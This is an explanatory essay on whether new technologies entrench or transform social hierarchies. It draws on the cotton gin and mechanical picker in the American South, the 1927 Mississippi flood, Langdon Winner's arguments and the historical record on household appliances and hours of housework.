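# When New Technology Entrenches Existing Social Roles Instead of Transforming Them

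## What it means for a technology to entrench a role

New technology can change how long a task takes or the standing of the person who does it, and it often changes only one of these. A washing machine shortens the time a load of laundry takes, but the same member of the household may go on doing all the laundry. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory while he was fighting the iron moulders' union. The machines produced worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, but unskilled men could run them, so McCormick could do without the skilled men who had organised the union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time he had broken the union. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, took the story from the historian Robert Ozanne as evidence that owners do not always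 buy machines for efficiency.

Historians, economists and sociologists have studied many such cases, partly because inventions are so often promoted as making people more equal. Enthusiasts described the factory system, the telephone, radio, television and nuclear power as democratising forces. Some hierarchies did give way, but others survived or grew steeper.

A role is a position with expected duties and standing, such as housewife, department head or junior clerk. A hierarchy is a lasting ranking of people, firms or places by power, income or standing, and the incumbent is whoever holds the stronger position when a technology arrives. Entrenchment means that the technology leaves the ranking unchanged or widens the gap, even if everyone is better off in absolute terms. Transformation means that the ranking reverses, narrows substantially or dissolves. Neither word implies that anyone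 intended the result. How much narrowing counts as substantial is a matter of judgement.

Suppose a junior clerk earns $30,000 a year and the head of the department earns $90,000. Some years after new software arrives, the clerk earns $36,000 and the head $126,000. The clerk earns 20 per cent more, but this is still entrenchment because the head now earns 3.5 times as much as the clerk instead of three times. If the clerk's pay had instead risen to $45,000 and the head's to $112,500, the ratio would have fallen to 2.5, but the gap in dollars would have grown from $60,000 to $67,500. Calling that a narrowing requires first specifying that ratios are what matter.

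### Determinism and social shaping

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and then shapes society. A famous example is the historian Lynn White's argument that the stirrup produced feudalism. Before the stirrup reached Western Europe, a horseman who swung his sword too hard was liable to fall off. With stirrups he could fight at full force from the saddle, but this kind of warfare needed armour, war horses and long training. According to White, Frankish society reorganised itself around a landed warrior class to pay for them.

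The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in their *Introductory essay* to a collection on the social shaping of technology, replied that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Other conditions must have mattered among the Franks, such as the decline of European trade, which left land as the only reliable source of wealth. MacKenzie and Wajcman accepted a soft version of determinism as a theory of society, since technology plainly affects how people live together, but they rejected determinism as a theory of technology. They argued that inventions do not reach society from outside, and that people who believe they do will try to adapt to machines and give up trying to shape them.

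Determinism also has a more recent defence, based on competition rather than any inner logic of machines. Allan Dafoe, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that technology only creates an option, and that military and economic competition pushes everyone to take it. Once one group gains an advantage from a new tool, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. This explains well why adoption spreads, but not who will rank above whom once everyone has adopted the tool.

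The rival view, social shaping, holds that people with power choose which machines get built and how they work, and that the social result follows from those choices. Wajcman's *TechnoFeminism* retells the historian David Noble's study of automatic machine tools in the United States after the Second World War. Engineers could use record playback, which repeated a skilled machinist's recorded movements, or numerical control, which followed a mathematical programme written by a technician. Suppliers and aerospace managers suppressed record playback because they wanted to depend less on unionised craftsmen. But the numerically controlled tools did not run well without skilled machinists, so only part of the intended shift of power from shop floor to office took place.

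A technology can produce a lopsided outcome without anyone planning it. Winner's example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s on. It cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000 and paid off only on very large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, but total production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two critics of the project, William Friedland and Amy Barton, explicitly said the inventors did not intend to concentrate the industry. Winner blamed a longer history in which agricultural research at public universities had tended to favour large producers, which made a machine suited to them a likely result.

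Winner thought that some technologies require a particular kind of authority, so not every social result is a matter of choice. His clearest case was the atom bomb, which any government, democratic or not, must keep under a rigid chain of command. Friedrich Engels had made a similar argument about cotton mills in 1872, saying that workers have to keep time with the steam engine whoever owns the mill. It is hard to tell a real requirement from an arrangement that merely suits the people in charge, as Winner's own forecasts show. He expected uranium to run short, reactors to turn to plutonium, and the danger of theft to bring surveillance and a loss of civil liberties. By 1999, as MacKenzie and Wajcman noted, uranium showed no sign of running out and the modest recycling of spent fuel had not restricted anyone's liberties.

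His advice on timing has held up better. People have the most choice when they first introduce a technology, and less as they invest in equipment and form habits around it. On this reasoning, a role is easiest to change in a technology's early years.

In the early 1980s enthusiasts expected the personal computer to make society more equal. Winner (1984), in *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, collected their forecasts. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider imagined politics as a giant teleconference between candidates and voters, and other writers expected rule by entrenched elites to fade as information spread. Winner found that the forecasts rested on four assumptions: that people lack information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information equalises power. He rejected all four. More information does little for people who have not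 had the schooling to use it, and he pointed to the recruits whom the US Army turned away because they could not read its manuals. Knowledge may bring no power, since a person can understand a situation perfectly and be unable to do anything about it. And democracy rests on the people's claim to rule, which more data cannot create.

The most important objection here is that a cheap computer makes its owner more capable but does not improve their position relative to large organisations, which buy computers too and have the staff and money to do more with them. Winner wrote that a citizen with a personal computer is no more a match for the National Security Agency than a hang glider pilot is for the US Air Force. He named transnational companies, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and the military as the likely beneficiaries, and guessed that any computer revolution would have "a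 distinctly conservative character". This is close to what later researchers call the amplification model, in which a technology strengthens the forces already at work in an institution. Winner's case was mostly reasoning, but for evidence he relied on field studies such as those in *Computers and Politics* (1982), by James Danziger and colleagues, who usually found powerful groups adapting computers to keep control. He also allowed that a society could steer computing toward equality if it made a deliberate effort, and complained that the enthusiasts never proposed one.

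### The rebound in hours

A machine that makes a task quicker may save less time than expected, or none, because people may want more of the task done. This rise in demand is called the rebound.

Suppose that a task takes time t per unit, where a unit might be one shirt washed or one letter typed. Let q be the number of units people want, and suppose that demand has a constant elasticity e with respect to the time cost, so that a 1 per cent fall in t raises q by about e per cent. Then q = A × t^(−e), where A is a constant. Total hours H are the time per unit multiplied by the number of units:

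H = t × q = A × t^(1−e)

If a machine halves t, total hours change by a factor of (1/2)^(1−e). For a task that used to take ten hours a week, the results are these:

| Elasticity e | Units done, compared with before | Total hours, compared with before | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 71% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 2 times | 100% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 141% | 14.1 |

At e = 0, the machine saves the full five hours. At e = 0.5 it saves 2.9 hours, and at e = 1 it saves none because people do twice as much. Above 1, people work longer hours than before.

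Energy economists use the same rule for fuel. For small changes, Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006) state in *The Rebound Effect* that the percentage change in energy use for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency equals the percentage change in demand for the service minus one. If a 1 per cent gain in fuel economy leads people to drive 0.1 per cent further, petrol use falls by 0.9 per cent. If demand rises by more than 1 per cent, energy use rises, which energy economists call backfire. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell point out that time should behave similarly, since people with faster transport may travel further and people with faster washing may wash more often.

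The formula is a simplification, and most corrections to it reduce the rebound. Time is seldom the only cost, so if the machine is expensive or the task also needs materials, the full cost per unit falls by less than the time does, and demand rises by less. Elasticity also isn't constant, because demand responds less once people have enough. A household that is already warm gains little from more heating, which is why studies of energy programmes often find larger rebounds among poor families than among rich ones. Simple comparisons can also overstate the rebound. People who expect to drive a lot may choose economical cars, so some of the extra driving in those cars was already planned. Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender, whose work on American driving Dimitropoulos and Sorrell discuss, found that a simple regression overstated the short-run rebound by 88 per cent and the long-run rebound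 by 53 per cent, compared with a model that let distance and fuel economy influence each other. Comparing households with and without a time-saving appliance can produce the same error.

Whether a technology entrenches a role depends on the role's rank as well as its hours. A typist paid by the hour may welcome highly elastic demand because it keeps her in work, while a person doing unpaid housework gets no rest from it. The role's rank stays the same in both cases.

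### Telling entrenchment from transformation

A claim that a technology entrenched or transformed a role needs an outcome, a comparison group and a span of time, and changing any of these can change the conclusion. For the tomato harvester, an observer who looked only at the cost of harvesting a ton, and not at the number of growers, would miss what happened to the small farms. The comparison is harder. The number of growers fell from 4,000 to 600, but some of those farms might have closed without the machine, so it would help to know what happened over the same years to growers whose crops still needed picking by hand. The time span matters because an accountant would have judged McCormick's moulding machines a failure after three years, even though the union had not come back.

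The best-known example in this field is disputed. Robert Moses directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s. Winner, following Robert Caro's biography, wrote that Moses had the overpasses on his Long Island parkways built too low for buses to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the public park at Jones Beach. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges traced the claim to two interviews, one with a planner recalling bridges almost half a century old. He also found that American parkways generally barred all commercial traffic, including buses, so buses could not have used the parkways even if the bridges had been higher, and that visitors could reach the Long Island beaches by other roads. Moses did veto a railway branch to Jones Beach, though historians dispute his motive.

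The historian Thomas Campanella later compared bridge heights, and NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports his measurements. The eastbound bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, substantially lower than those on the earlier parkways that had served as models. This gives some support to the suspicion about Moses's intentions, but the bridges' effect on who got to the beach remains doubtful. The story spread anyway. In 1998 Joerges counted 151 journal citations of Winner's essay and the book that reprinted it, and he found that other writers had changed the details in retelling it.

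Vivid cases that fit the thesis are easy to remember and repeat, but a collection of them can mislead even when every one is true. Suppose a historian gathers ten technologies that entrenched an incumbent and finds that in nine of them the incumbent could afford the new machine before anyone else. To tell whether early access to capital explains the entrenchment, the historian must also look at technologies that overthrew an incumbent. If the incumbent could have bought first in nine out of ten of those cases too, early access to capital doesn't explain why some incumbents kept their place and others lost it.

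## The cotton gin and the cotton picker, 1793 to the 1960s

The cotton gin greatly increased the demand for field workers in the American South, and the mechanical picker later made it collapse. The gin, which Eli Whitney invented in 1793, separates cotton fibre from the seeds. The picker, which went into commercial production in 1948, gathers the cotton from the field. Access to capital doesn't explain their opposite effects, because landowners could afford both machines and field workers could afford neither.

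### How the gin moved the bottleneck

Most American cotton is upland cotton, which grows well inland, while the finer Sea Island cotton grew mainly along the coasts of Georgia, South Carolina and Florida. The common upland variety of the colonial period had fuzzy seeds to which the fibre, or lint, clung. According to the Digital Public Library of America's *Cotton Gin and the Expansion of Slavery*, an enslaved person needed about ten hours to clean one pound of lint by hand, while two people with a gin could clean about fifty pounds in the same time. The gin cut the labour per pound from about ten hours to about 0.4 hours.

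*Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) cites economic historian Stanley Lebergott's estimate that a field hand picked roughly 50 pounds of cotton a day around 1800. Most of that weight was seed. If a third was lint, a day's picking gave about 17 pounds of it, which would take 170 hours to clean by hand but less than seven with a gin. Before the gin, a planter who sent more people to pick would mostly have ended up with more uncleaned cotton. With the gin, cleaning kept up with the harvest, and a plantation's output depended on how much its workers could plant, weed and pick. Those jobs were done by hand for as long as slavery lasted.

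A machine substitutes for labour if it reduces demand for labour, and complements labour if it raises that demand. The gin did both, replacing labour in cleaning and making field labour more valuable. The effect in the fields was far larger because demand for cotton rose once it was easier to clean. According to the online journal Commonplace, British manufacturers had mechanised yarn and cloth production during the eighteenth century and wanted much more raw cotton. Upland cotton could meet that demand because it could grow across a vast area of the interior.

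The crop figures below come from Macmillan's *Growth of Cotton Production in the United States, 1790–1830* and, for 1810 onward, FRED's *Cotton Crop for United States*. The population figures come from the National Archives' Prologue Magazine and the Digital Public Library of America.

| Year | Cotton crop (bales) | Enslaved population |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3,000 | 697,624 |
| 1810 | 178,000 | 1,191,362 |
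| 1850 | 2,136,000 | more than 3 million |
| 1860 | 3,841,000 | nearly 4 million |

Congress banned the import of enslaved Africans in 1807, and from then on the enslaved population grew almost entirely through births, too slowly to keep pace with demand. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that the real price of an enslaved man of prime working age rose by 1.9 per cent a year from 1804 to 1860, nearly tripling. On the eve of the Civil War a prime field hand cost about $1,500 in New Orleans, according to *Slavery*, a statistical reference chapter by Engerman, Sutch and Wright. The total market value of enslaved people rose from $291 million in 1805 to more than $3 billion in 1860, and in 1859 they accounted for 44 per cent of all wealth in the cotton-growing states.

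Owners took the gains from this increase, and enslaved people suffered forced migration because of it. Mississippi's enslaved population grew from 17,088 in 1810 to 436,631 in 1860. Owners moved about half of the migrants west through slave markets and the rest in whole plantation groups. The gin did lead to better positions for a few enslaved workers. *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South* (Bisno 2026) describes planters who appointed enslaved men as ginners and spared them the most gruelling tasks. But planters usually built the gin house in the middle of the fields, where they also used it to watch everyone else.

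### How much the gin itself mattered

According to the popular account, slavery was dying out before Whitney's cotton gin. *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*, in Invention & Technology, says the gin "pumped new life into the fading institution of slavery". Some evidence from the upper South supports this account. The number of free Black people in Virginia rose from 12,866 in 1790 to 30,570 in 1810, and nearly a quarter of Maryland's Black population was free by that year.

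In South Carolina, by contrast, slavery was already growing before the gin, so the gin did not save it from decline. *South Carolina Slave Prices, 1722-1809* (Mancall, Rosenbloom and Weiss, 2000) uses estate inventories to trace the prices of adult men. Prices rose sharply from about 1770, dipped briefly in the 1790s, and by the first decade of the nineteenth century had more than doubled from their mid-eighteenth-century level. The price of rice explained most of the movement. In the state's backcountry, where cotton was about to spread, the enslaved population had already grown from about 6,000 in 1770 to 29,000 in 1790. In the upper South, the gin may have helped to stop the movement toward freedom, since owners in Virginia could now sell people to cotton planters at rising prices. Fear of revolt after Nat Turner's rebellion in 1831 also led nearly all the Southern states to restrict the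 freeing of slaves.

Historian Angela Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) challenged Whitney's importance. Gins that squeezed out the seeds between two rollers had existed for centuries, and she dates the shift to saw gins like Whitney's to 1796–1830. In her view, nineteenth-century writers overlooked the older machines because they judged the South's earlier choices in light of its failure in the Civil War. Census Bureau figures give her some support, since the crop grew from 4,000 bales in 1791 to 10,000 in 1793, before Whitney had a patent. But the crop was still tiny, and part of the growth was probably Sea Island cotton.

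Olmstead and Rhode accept that cleaning was less of an obstacle than textbooks suggest. They point out that some upland cotton had smooth black seeds and did not need a saw gin. These plants were more prone to disease, and in one test only 28 per cent of their crop was lint, compared with 40 per cent for fuzzy-seeded plants. So planters could probably have grown upland cotton inland without the saw gin, but with lower yields.

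Olmstead and Rhode also argue that historians have neglected the cotton plants. They assembled 704,800 daily observations of the work of 6,200 enslaved people from the records of 142 plantations, and found that the average amount a person picked in a day quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. They credit mainly new varieties, many of them bred from Mexican cotton with large bolls. The historian Edward Baptist argued in *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (The Junto, 2015) that increasingly intense coercion drove the rise. Olmstead and Rhode replied in *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018) that Baptist and two other historians had mishandled the evidence. Planters certainly used coercion to make people pick, but coercion does not easily explain why picking rates jumped when a variety called Petit Gulf arrived in the late 1820s. Under either explanation, faster picking did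 not reduce the demand for pickers.

The cotton boom depended on land and foreign demand as well as the gin. By 1840 a worker in the newer cotton states to the west produced twice as much as one in the older states, according to *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010). The United States had opened that western land to planters by driving out Native nations. The price of enslaved people generally rose and fell with British demand for cotton. The gin, the land and the demand all raised the value of a field hand to an owner.

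### Sharecropping and the flood of 1927

After emancipation, many Black families became sharecroppers, who farmed part of a landowner's land for a share of the crop. Southern legislatures made it hard for them to do anything else. Anti-enticement laws stopped planters from hiring each other's workers, and vagrancy laws made it a crime to be unemployed and homeless. Planters also offered their workers some protection from white violence, which gave them a reason to stay.

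Southern planters hardly used tractors before the 1930s, although tractors could already do much of the work before harvest. Picking still took many workers, and a planter who replaced families with a tractor in spring might not find them again in autumn. The need for pickers therefore kept labour on the land all year.

To test whether cheap labour was holding back machines, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied a disaster that loosened the planters' hold. Their model gives the wage that a planter had to pay a Black worker as

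w_home = w_outside − a − m

where w_outside is what the worker could earn elsewhere, a is the value of the planter's protection, and m is the cost of moving, spread over future years. Suppose that the outside wage is $100, protection is worth $20 and moving costs $15. The planter can then keep the worker for $65. If something halves both a and m, the planter has to pay $82.50 or lose the worker.

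In 1927 the Mississippi broke its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up refugee camps that held 45 per cent of the Black population from flooded areas of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, but in practice local planters ran them. Guards forced people to work on the levees and beat anyone they caught trying to leave. Planters could apply to have "their" labour returned. The camps destroyed much of the refugees' trust in the planters' protection, and many families had already lost their homes, so they had less to lose by going north.

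Hornbeck and Naidu followed 163 cotton-growing counties in four states through the censuses from 1900 to 1970. They compared counties by the share of their land flooded in 1927, adjusting for state and for conditions before the flood. Between 1920 and 1930 the Black share of the population fell by 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to dry ones, and it did not recover in later decades. There was no clear difference in farm machinery in 1930, but by 1940 its value had risen by 46 to 81 per cent in flooded counties relative to dry ones, depending on the controls. Farms in flooded counties later grew much larger.

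The gap between flooded and dry counties opened late and widened, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that farmers replaced equipment destroyed by the flood with modern machines. In that case the gap should have opened at once and closed as dry counties replaced their own equipment. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which did not flood, showed no similar change. The estimates for the 1950s and 1960s are less certain, since much else was changing in the South by then.

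Total population hardly changed in the flooded counties, because white newcomers replaced many of the Black residents who had left. But the planters had lost workers whom they could keep at low pay. Land prices should have jumped after the flood if landowners had expected to profit from mechanising, but they did not. This fits with how hard the planters had tried to stop people from leaving.

### The mechanical picker

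Farms with tractors still picked their cotton by hand. The picker that International Harvester began to produce commercially in 1948 pushed rotating barbed spindles through the plant to pull off the cotton. A newspaper in the Utah Digital Newspapers collection reported that full mechanisation, from weeding to picking, cut the labour on an acre of cotton from 118 hours to 19.7 in a North Carolina experiment.

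Machines picked 10 per cent of the American crop by 1951 and 90 per cent about sixteen years later. Heinicke and Grove (2008), in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, give the dates for the average state in each region:

| Region | Machines pick 10% of the crop | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| West | 1951 | 11 |
| Delta states | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast | 1960 | 9 |

Heinicke and Grove doubt that Southern customs did much to delay adoption of the picker once it was on sale. The Delta and the Southeast had similar racial orders, yet the Delta reached 10 per cent mechanical harvesting only two years after the West and seven years before the Southeast. They give more weight to conditions such as dry weather and flat fields. Planters who had fought to keep their workers in 1927 gave them up quickly once a machine could do the harvest.

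Economists disagree about whether machines pushed cotton pickers out or better jobs drew them away. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 per cent of the decline in hand picking to factory wages and 21 per cent to machines. The historian Donald Holley's *The Second Great Emancipation* (2000) put the shares at 60 and 40. But if factories had been drawing workers away faster than machines replaced them, planters would have had to raise pay. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke 2003) shows that real pay for picking fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964. Based on estimates for twelve states, it attributes most of the decline in hand picking to falling demand for pickers, chiefly because of machines and federal programmes that reduced cotton acreage. It also quotes Mae Bertha Carter, who remembered when the machines arrived: "That was the time we was told to leave the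 farm."

### More valuable labour and the freedom to leave

The gin made the labour of a subordinate group more valuable and the picker replaced that labour, but this difference alone doesn't determine who gained. When labour becomes more valuable, an employer has to share some of the increase in value with workers who can leave. Enslaved people could not leave, so the increase went into their purchase price.

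Egypt is a useful comparison because its cotton boom did not depend on a new machine. When the American Civil War cut off Lancashire's cotton supply, Egypt quadrupled its output. Mohamed Saleh, in *Export Booms and Labor Coercion*, compared the Egyptian censuses of 1848 and 1868 and found that rural coercion increased. Agricultural slavery appeared, with people imported from Sudan. Higher demand for labour had made control over workers more profitable.

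The large steam-powered gins of the 1850s displaced some enslaved workers, as Bisno notes, but did not free them. Sharecroppers, unlike enslaved workers, could move, which gave them the most leverage while planters still needed their labor, as in 1927. By the 1950s, a planter with a picking machine had little reason to offer a departing family anything.

The picker did weaken one part of the old order. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that Southern politicians stopped blocking federal welfare programmes once landowners no longer needed a captive workforce, and Holley thinks that mechanisation opened the way for the civil rights movement. It is hard to separate either proposed effect from those of the New Deal and the Second World War. Many migrants probably did better in the North, but displaced sharecroppers did not gain power in the places they came from, and they had no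 land to fall back on. By 1950, the proportion of farms with Black operators in the flooded counties had already fallen by about a quarter since 1920, relative to dry counties. Some displaced workers stayed in the region and moved to small towns nearby. The federal government heavily subsidised the mechanisation of cotton, but proposals to retrain or relocate the workers never became law.

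## Household appliances and hours of housework, 1900 to today

Household appliances replaced labour, and people expected them to free the housewife. In 1918 General Electric advertised its vacuum cleaner as better than a maid because it did not quit, get drunk or demand higher wages, according to Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* Other advertisements promised the buyer an afternoon free for shopping. By the middle of the century sociologists were writing as if the promise had come true. Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976) summarised their view that factories had taken over most of what women used to make, machines had eased the remaining chores, and the modern wife had so little left to do that she became anxious, divorced her husband or looked for a job.

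About 24 per cent of American dwellings had electricity in 1917 and about 80 per cent in 1930. Cowan's figure of 47 per cent for 1920 leaves out farmhouses, so it overstates the increase from 1917. Electric irons spread fastest. A woman using the old flatirons had to keep reheating them on the stove, which kept the kitchen hot for most of the day, even in summer. In 1929 a survey of 100 Ford employees found electric irons in 98 of their homes and washing machines in 49. These washing machines still needed someone to stand by, add the soap, stop and start the motor and feed the wet clothes through a wringer. The automatic machine, which spins the water out, went on sale in 1938 and remained expensive until after the Second World War.

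Cowan wanted to know what middle-class housewives did with the time they saved. Her main sources were women's magazines of the 1920s. These are better evidence of what editors and advertisers expected of women than of what women did, so she checked them against censuses and local surveys. She concluded that housewives were working about as long as before, and she gives several reasons in her article and her 1983 book, *More Work for Mother*.

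### Where the saved time went

The loss of help is the easiest to document. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of household servants in the United States fell from about 1.85 million to 1.41 million while the country gained about four million households, so the number of servants per thousand households fell from about 91 to 58. Unmarried daughters and aunts, who used to help without pay, were finding jobs downtown. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (2008), the economist Valerie Ramey estimates that servants worked eight hours a week for the average household in 1900 and one hour by 1950. In the 1920s, one wife in Muncie, Indiana, told the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd, "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid."

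Cowan could not establish whether the decline in servants or the spread of appliances came first. Families had more reason to buy machines as servants became scarcer and more expensive, and less reason to hire servants once they had machines. She hypothesized that advertisers encouraged both changes, since households without maids bought more appliances.

Families also stopped buying services. By the 1920s almost every urban neighbourhood had a steam laundry, and even some very poor households paid a laundress. A washing machine cost money once, and the wife's labour cost the family no cash, so many families bought the machine and did the washing at home. The car had a similar effect. Grocers, bakers and doctors used to come to the house, but as more women learned to drive, customers had to do the travelling instead. A time-use researcher quoted by Invention & Technology wrote in 1974 that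 women spent about one working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours a week in the 1920s.

Standards of cleanliness and child care also rose. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt went into the wash. Housewives began to change both sheets every week instead of moving the top one to the bottom, and they vacuumed their rugs every week, whereas earlier families had beaten theirs twice a year. Mothers had fewer children but sterilised bottles, weighed their babies daily and drove their children to music lessons. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whose argument Ramey reports, traces much of this to the germ theory of disease, which persuaded women, just as electric appliances were coming in, that a dirty house could make their families ill. Cowan admitted that she could not prove the rise in standards, because people seldom record how often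 they change their sheets.

Some machines saved time for family members other than the housewife. Ruth Schwartz Cowan's clearest example is the cast-iron stove of the nineteenth century, which burned less wood than an open hearth. Men and boys had less wood to cut and carry, but women went on cooking. *Home appliances and gender gap of time spent on unpaid housework* (Vu, 2016) uses a sentence from her book as an epigraph: "Stoves were labor-saving devices but the labor that they saved was male." American time studies began only around 1912, so nobody can check this against measured hours.

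As a result, the middle-class housewife, who had managed other workers, now did the manual work herself. Emily Post's etiquette book of 1937 introduced a Mrs Three-in-One, who was her own cook, waitress and hostess. Magazines also told the housewife that laundry and cooking were expressions of love, which made these tasks hard to hand over to anyone else. For poorer women, the machines brought a higher standard of living, with cleaner clothes and larger homes than their mothers had kept. The appliances therefore narrowed a gap between richer and poorer housewives, but wives still did the housework.

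### Counting the hours

*Time Spent in Housework*, published by the sociologist Joann Vanek in Scientific American in 1974, is the best-known test of the expectation that appliances would reduce housework. After Congress passed the Purnell Act in 1925, government home economists had asked more than 3,000 housewives, most of them on farms, to record everything they did for seven days. Vanek compared twelve of these studies with a national survey from 1965. Housewives averaged about 53 hours of housework a week over the whole period, and those of the mid-1960s worked slightly longer than those of the 1920s. Women with electricity and plumbing spent as much time on housework as women without them.

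Ramey went back to the original studies and compared the hours by task:

| Hours per week | Farm housewives, 1920s | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| House and grounds | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Clothing | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Looking after children and other people | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
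| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Compared with town housewives of the 1920s, those of 1965 spent eight hours less a week on food and clothing and about seven hours more on shopping, management and the care of other people. Under the rebound rule, total hours stay constant when the elasticity of demand is 1, but here most of the saved time went into different tasks. Laundry alone fits the rule better, taking 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964, according to Invention & Technology. Ramey's clothing category also covers mending and sewing, so its decline probably came from families buying ready-made clothes.

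Stanley Lebergott estimated that housework fell by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966, and other economists repeated his figure. Ramey traced it to two mistakes. One of Lebergott's sources was a dissertation by John Leeds, who surveyed 60 Pennsylvania families between 1912 and 1914. The wives estimated that they worked 56 hours a week, while servants and relatives did another 46. Lebergott used the combined total of 102 hours instead of the wives' 56. His other source was the feminist writer Charlotte Perkins Gilman, who invented her numbers for a hypothetical example.

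The diaries had a weakness too, since the women who kept them were not typical of the country. To correct for this, Ramey used an Oregon survey from the 1920s to estimate how a housewife's weekly hours depended on her family and schooling:

Hours = 44.1 + 1.9 × number of children + 16.9 if the youngest is under one + 6.9 if the youngest is one to five + 6.1 if she had no high school education

She then put national averages from the census into the formula. In 1900 the average housewife had 1.94 children. Of all housewives, 13 per cent had a baby under one, 31 per cent had a youngest child aged one to five, and 95 per cent had no high school education. With these figures, the formula gives 58 hours of housework a week for 1900. The same calculation gives 52.5 hours for 1960. The formula leaves out electricity and plumbing because they made no measurable difference in the Oregon data.

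This method assumes that only changes in families and schooling affected the hours before 1960, but that assumption can be tested. The nationally representative 1965 survey found 51.8 hours, very close to the estimate for 1960. Ramey also fitted a formula to the 1965 housewives and used it to predict the hours of Oregon women in the 1920s. The prediction was 51.8 hours, and the women had recorded 52.7. If appliances had sharply cut the work of comparable families, neither prediction should have come so close.

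Housewives are only part of the story, because the number of women without paid jobs was shrinking. Ramey's estimates for people aged 18 to 64 are these:

| Hours per week | Married housewives | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 58.0 | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| 1965 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 11.2 |
| 1975 | 43.5 | 32.1 | 12.1 |
| 2005 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 16.8 |

Women's weekly hours of housework fell by six between 1900 and 1965 and by almost twelve more by 2005, while men's rose by thirteen over the century. The early figures for men are weak because they come from a few small studies, and Ramey used the 1920s estimate for 1900. But even if men did twice as much in 1900 as she estimates, women still did several times more.

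Vanek and Ramey agree more than their main findings suggest. Vanek compared housewives in the 1920s with housewives in 1965 and found no decline in hours of housework. Ramey finds a decline of about four hours a week between the same dates, which she attributes to smaller families and more schooling. The large drop in women's hours came after 1965, when Vanek's comparison ends, and much of it came from women taking jobs. Ramey's averages imply that about 43 per cent of women were employed in 1965 and 67 per cent in 2005. If employed women and women without jobs had each kept their 1965 hours, the shift in employment alone would have lowered the average for all women from 41 hours a week to about 35, roughly half of the actual fall.

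The rest came mostly from a sudden drop in housework among women without jobs between 1965 and 1975. Married housewives spent about eight fewer hours a week on housework in 1975 than in 1965, and changes in family size and schooling explain only about one of those hours. Time spent cooking and caring for clothes fell most. Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester reduced housework more than washing machines and vacuum cleaners had. She also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement as possible causes, and doesn't settle on one.

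Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, say that newly available evidence refutes Vanek. They recovered many of the original diaries from the National Archives and compared them with recent ones, covering 85 years of rural women's time. Because that period includes the drop in housework after 1965, the claim in their title is compatible with Ramey's finding that housewives' hours barely changed before then.

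### Homes with and without the machine

Researchers in this dispute used the passage of time as a proxy for appliance ownership. Families in 1965 had more machines than families in 1925, but they also had different food, clothes and ideas about children. *Appliances and their impact* (2004), by Bittman, Rice and Wajcman, used a 1997 Australian survey that recorded both how people spent their time and which appliances they owned. In this survey, appliances rarely reduced women's unpaid work, and some were associated with more of it.

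Gershuny objected in 2004 that owners may differ from non-owners in ways the survey did not measure. A family with muddy children, for instance, may buy a better washing machine because it has more washing to do.

In Vu's study of 36,480 Vietnamese couples in 2008, wives spent between 40 and 59 minutes a day more on housework than their husbands, depending on the method of estimation. The gap was about 17 minutes wider in homes with a gas cooker. Husbands in those homes were 6 per cent less likely to do any housework, and wives were 0.6 per cent less likely. Vu suggests that some of the men had been collecting and chopping firewood, which a gas cooker makes unnecessary. This is similar to Cowan's account of the stove.

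The size of the effect is uncertain. When Vu estimated husbands' and wives' time separately, having a gas cooker was associated with 1.8 fewer minutes a day for husbands and 3.8 more for wives, which widens the gap by 5.6 minutes rather than 17. People also reported their average day over the past year from memory, which is less reliable than keeping a diary. Among couples who both worked only for wages, the gas cooker made no clear difference to the gap.

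Evidence from Egypt is more encouraging. In *Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women's Unpaid Care Work in Egypt*, Assaad and Ragab (2026) analysed a 2023 survey in which almost 13,000 married women described the previous day. Women with a cooker or stove spent about 38 minutes less on chores than similar women without one. Automatic washing machines made no clear difference overall, but among women who worked outside the home, those with a machine spent about 26 minutes less on chores. Women with microwave ovens spent 15 minutes more on chores, though the ovens are unlikely to be the cause.

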